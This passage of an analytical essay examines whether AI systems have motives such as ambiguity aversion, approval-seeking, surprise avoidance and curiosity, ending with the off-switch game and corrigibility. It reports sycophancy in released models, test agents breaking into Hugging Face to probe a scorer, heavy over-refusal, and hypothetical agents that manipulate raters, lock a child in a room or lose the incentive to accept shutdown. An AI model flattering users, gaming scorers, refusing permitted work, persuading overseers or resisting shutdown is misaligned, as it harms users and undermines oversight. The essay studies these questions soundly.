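Imitation is a plausible explanation for at least part of the pattern. Texts about the card puzzle usually give the correct answer, while texts about Ellsberg's urns report that people choose the known odds and often call the choice reasonable. A model that reproduced its training text would solve the first and make the human choice in the second. The wider results of Bini and colleagues fit this explanation. Compared with older models of similar scale, the advanced models were about 41 percentage points more likely to give rational answers to questions about beliefs, but 23 points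 less likely to do so on questions about preferences. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, another explanation for the second result, that developers train advanced models more heavily on human feedback and so bring them closer to human preferences.

In tests of whether instructions could change the answers, telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers to the preference questions rational about 4 percentage points more often. For questions about risk and loss, adding a summary of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings on human biases made rational answers about 29 points less common than with that instruction alone. This drop would make sense if the model treated the summary as a guide to what people say rather than as a list of mistakes to avoid.

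A better test would change the structure of the problem and see whether the answer changes too. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The game has an infinite expected value, but people will pay only a small amount to play. A model that also bids little may be weighing the risk or just repeating the familiar human answer, and changing the game can help distinguish the two. For the urns, an experimenter could say that a fair coin had decided the colour of each ball in the second urn, so that a draw from it had a known chance of one half. An ambiguity-averse agent should then stop avoiding that urn, but a model imitating human answers might still choose the one with the stated mixture.

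Experiments could also vary the amount of evidence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models, and some of its questions replace the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. If a model avoids an unknown urn because it lacks evidence, it should avoid the urn less after seeing 100 draws than after 20.

Newer models may behave differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of 5 to 15. On average, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk neutral. They conclude that newer models increasingly just maximise expected value.

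Wording also matters less than it did. Apart from the most extreme rewordings, changing the question's phrasing, order or format moved the value that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 put on the gamble by less than 0.2 tokens. For Claude Opus 5, the value moved by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens. These figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although one passage in the paper calls it the most stable. Opus 5 was also more averse to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues take this as a sign that making models larger doesn't inevitably make them risk-neutral.

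All these gambles had stated odds, so they don't measure attitudes to ambiguity. A model that averages over the possible mixtures of an unknown urn would give that urn the same value as the urn with a known mixture. If recent models do this, their choice between the urns would depend only on how they break ties.

Even a careful statistical analysis can fail to isolate ambiguity aversion. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among urn gambles with different amounts of ambiguity. He assumed that a model picks each gamble with a probability proportional to

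e^(α × expected utility),

so that a larger α means its choices follow expected utility more closely. For GPT-4o, his estimate of α fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to about 52 at 1.5. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and two gambles differ by 0.02, this lowers the chance of picking the better one from about 90% to 74%. The results for Claude were inconclusive.

Helzner stresses that his method can't detect ambiguity aversion. A model may avoid an unknown urn because it is averse to ambiguity, gives red too low a probability, or chooses partly at random, and his formula can't distinguish these causes. The urn experiments on language models therefore show a regular pattern of answers but give little reason to think the models have a motive that every rational agent would share.

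### Flattery and the wish for approval

A model can flatter its users without wanting their approval, because training can instil flattery as a habit. An agent *seeks* approval if approval is one of its goals, and it would then switch from flattery to another behaviour if that won more approval.

There is good evidence that AI models flatter users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating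 someone.

Neither result shows that a model seeks approval. Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak essay and says she gives top ratings only to reviewers who find serious faults. A model that flatters out of habit might still praise the essay, but one that seeks approval would criticise it, and would have a reason to invent faults if the essay were excellent. Now suppose the model has good reason to believe that nobody will read or rate its comments. A model that flatters out of habit would still do so, but one that seeks approval only from actual readers would have no reason to flatter.

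To correct a habit, a developer can change the ratings that produced it. But an agent with approval as a goal might respond to the new ratings by finding another way to please the raters, or by interfering with the ratings. Byrnes's human Approval Reward differs from both because it also works when people only imagine an audience.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. This suggests an instrumental motive, because knowing how a test is scored helps an agent score well, whereas general curiosity would give it no special reason to investigate the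 scorer.

### Rewarding low surprise

Developers can also build these motives in on purpose. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for reaching states that were likely under a model of the states they had already visited. The reward for a state s is

log p(s),

which is its surprisal with the sign reversed. In the game Tetris, where blocks pile up until they fill the screen, the agents learned to clear rows without receiving any reward for doing so, because clearing rows keeps the board in familiar states.

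The method works well there because the game disrupts the board even if the agent does nothing. In an environment that changes little on its own, the same reward favours staying still, as in the dark-room problem.

A more capable agent has other ways to avoid surprise. Suppose a household robot predicts each hour which of four rooms a child will be in. If she is equally likely to be in any of them, her location has an entropy of 2 bits. The robot might learn her routine well enough to predict the right room 90% of the time, which lowers the entropy to about 0.63 bits if the other three rooms are equally likely the rest of the time. It could lower the entropy to 0 by locking her in one room. The reward is higher for locking her in than for learning her routine, because it doesn't depend on whether the robot predicts correctly by learning something or by removing the alternatives.

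In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) deliberately used this tendency to produce control. They rewarded agents for reducing uncertainty about the state of their surroundings, and the agents learned to find moving objects and then control them. This is useful for handling parts on an assembly line but dangerous when the objects are people.

Adding a reward for learning, as expected free energy does, makes an agent less likely to sit still, but it doesn't rule out the robot locking the door. To prevent that, the designer has to specify that the child should be free to move around, and the robot's behaviour then depends on this preference as well as on surprise.

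Some researchers want artificial agents whose goals come from keeping themselves going. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how engineers could build agents that are the source of their own values and needs, and propose modelling them with the free energy principle. They accept that the principle also describes swinging pendulums as inferring each other's states, but say this is "only a description". They therefore look for agents that actively change their relation to their surroundings, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food. They acknowledge critics who think the mathematics suits only systems that influence their surroundings in the same way their surroundings influence them, which is not true of an agent.

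Kiverstein and colleagues want an agent that regulates its actions to avoid situations that would end its existence. If they succeeded, the agent would have its own reason to avoid being switched off, which would be awkward. The general principle doesn't imply that every system it describes has such a reason.

### Rewarding novelty

Developers often want the opposite behaviour, especially when useful rewards are rare. An agent that must find a key, cross several rooms and open a door before it earns anything will seldom succeed by accident. A bonus for novelty rewards it for exploring along the way.

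Measuring novelty by prediction error has a well-known flaw, because some things never become predictable. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let agents switch it to random channels. The screen kept producing prediction errors, and agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

Over ten tosses, an agent rewarded for surprisal would get 10 bits from the fair coin but only 1 from the trick coin with two identical sides, so it would toss the fair coin even though it learns nothing from it. An agent rewarded for information would toss the trick coin once and then stop. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy of this kind, in which the reward depends on how much an agent's predictions improve.

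An agent rewarded for learning can still waste its time if there is always something trivial left to learn. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and earns 5 units of utility, while tossing a new trick coin takes one minute and earns 1 unit for the bit of information it provides. Ten minutes of tossing coins earns 10 units, so the agent never starts the task while new coins remain. An agent that wanted information only as a means would ignore the coins, because nothing it learned from them would affect the task.

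Lowering the reward for each bit to less than half a unit would solve this case, but might also stop the agent from exploring when it would be useful. Kouw's constraint, which sets a minimum for information gain, adjusts the reward automatically. The designer still has to choose the minimum, and the constraint doesn't distinguish useful facts from trivial ones.

### Judging acts by the worst plausible model

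A designer could also give an agent many models of its surroundings and have it follow the maxmin rule (infra-Bayesianism uses a form of this rule). This is appealing where one mistake could be disastrous, because the agent doesn't rely on the model it considers most likely being right.

An agent that chooses the act with the best worst-case value may do too little. Suppose a delivery robot has 100 models. Making a delivery is worth 10 under 99 of them and −1 under the last, while staying in the depot is worth 0 under all of them. If the models are equally likely, a delivery is worth 9.89 on average, but its worst value is −1, so the robot stays in the depot. Making the last model less likely doesn't help, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely a model is once it is in the set. Adding models can only lower an act's worst value or leave it unchanged, so a designer who includes every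 possibility may end up with a robot that never moves.

Caution under this rule can require action. If one of the models predicts that a patient will die without the delivery, staying in the depot might have a worst value of −50, and the robot would set out. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether the designer included the harms of doing nothing.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most credible models and can let a human mentor decide instead. A setting determines how many models it considers, and so how pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would very probably avoid causing events of a kind that had never happened before. It would also eventually do at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less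 and less often. The agent is idealised and needs far more computation than any real one has, but the result suggests that pessimism is more useful when an agent can ask for help instead of doing nothing.

Too much caution is also a problem in current models, although nobody has shown that a worst-case rule causes it. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refuses very often when they offer it risky choices. They worry that the most advanced models may be moving towards two extremes, with some refusing too much and others treating every decision as a calculation of expected value.

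### Letting a person decide

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, even if it doesn't dislike uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed this in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Its goal is whatever the person wants, but it isn't certain what that is.

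Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, its expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits and the person knows what she wants, she will allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot should therefore wait. Good's theorem applies here because the person's decision gives the robot free information before the act takes place. The robot needs only a single probability, so it can be neutral to ambiguity.

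The more confident the robot is, the less it gains by waiting. If the act is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p. When p is at least one half, the difference is 10(1 − p):

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Let the person decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
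| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Once the robot is certain, it has no incentive to wait, and even a tiny cost of waiting is enough to make it act.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth 10p − 10ε. The robot should then wait only if ε is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. A robot that is 90% sure should therefore act without waiting for a person who is wrong 20% of the time, which is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified but dangerous if it isn't.

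A robot's desire for approval can also make a person's confirmation uninformative. Suppose the robot can talk the person into saying yes every time, and each yes is worth an extra a to it. Asking honestly is worth 6 + 0.6a, since she agrees 60% of the time, while persuading her is worth 2 + a. If a is more than 10, the robot would rather persuade her, and her answer then carries no information about whether the act is good. A robot that wants only what she wants would rather ask honestly, because persuasion lowers the value of asking from 6 to 2.

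The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that a robot may be certain and wrong. Suppose a good act is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and a designer's mistake makes the robot certain that acts of some kind are good when 40% of them are bad. The robot sees no chance of learning anything from the person's answer. If asking first reduces the payoff by 0.1, it expects 10 from acting and 9.9 from asking, so it always acts without asking. It achieves 2 on average, although it could have achieved 5.9 by asking.

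In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which errors in a robot's programmed reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A designer could try to prevent this by never letting the robot's confidence rise above 99%, but a robot at that limit would gain at most 0.1 from waiting, and a person's time may well be worth more than that. Carey argues for systems that would obey the command under weaker assumptions, such as that a small, checked part of the system works correctly. Such a robot would stop when told to, even if it expected to learn nothing from the command.
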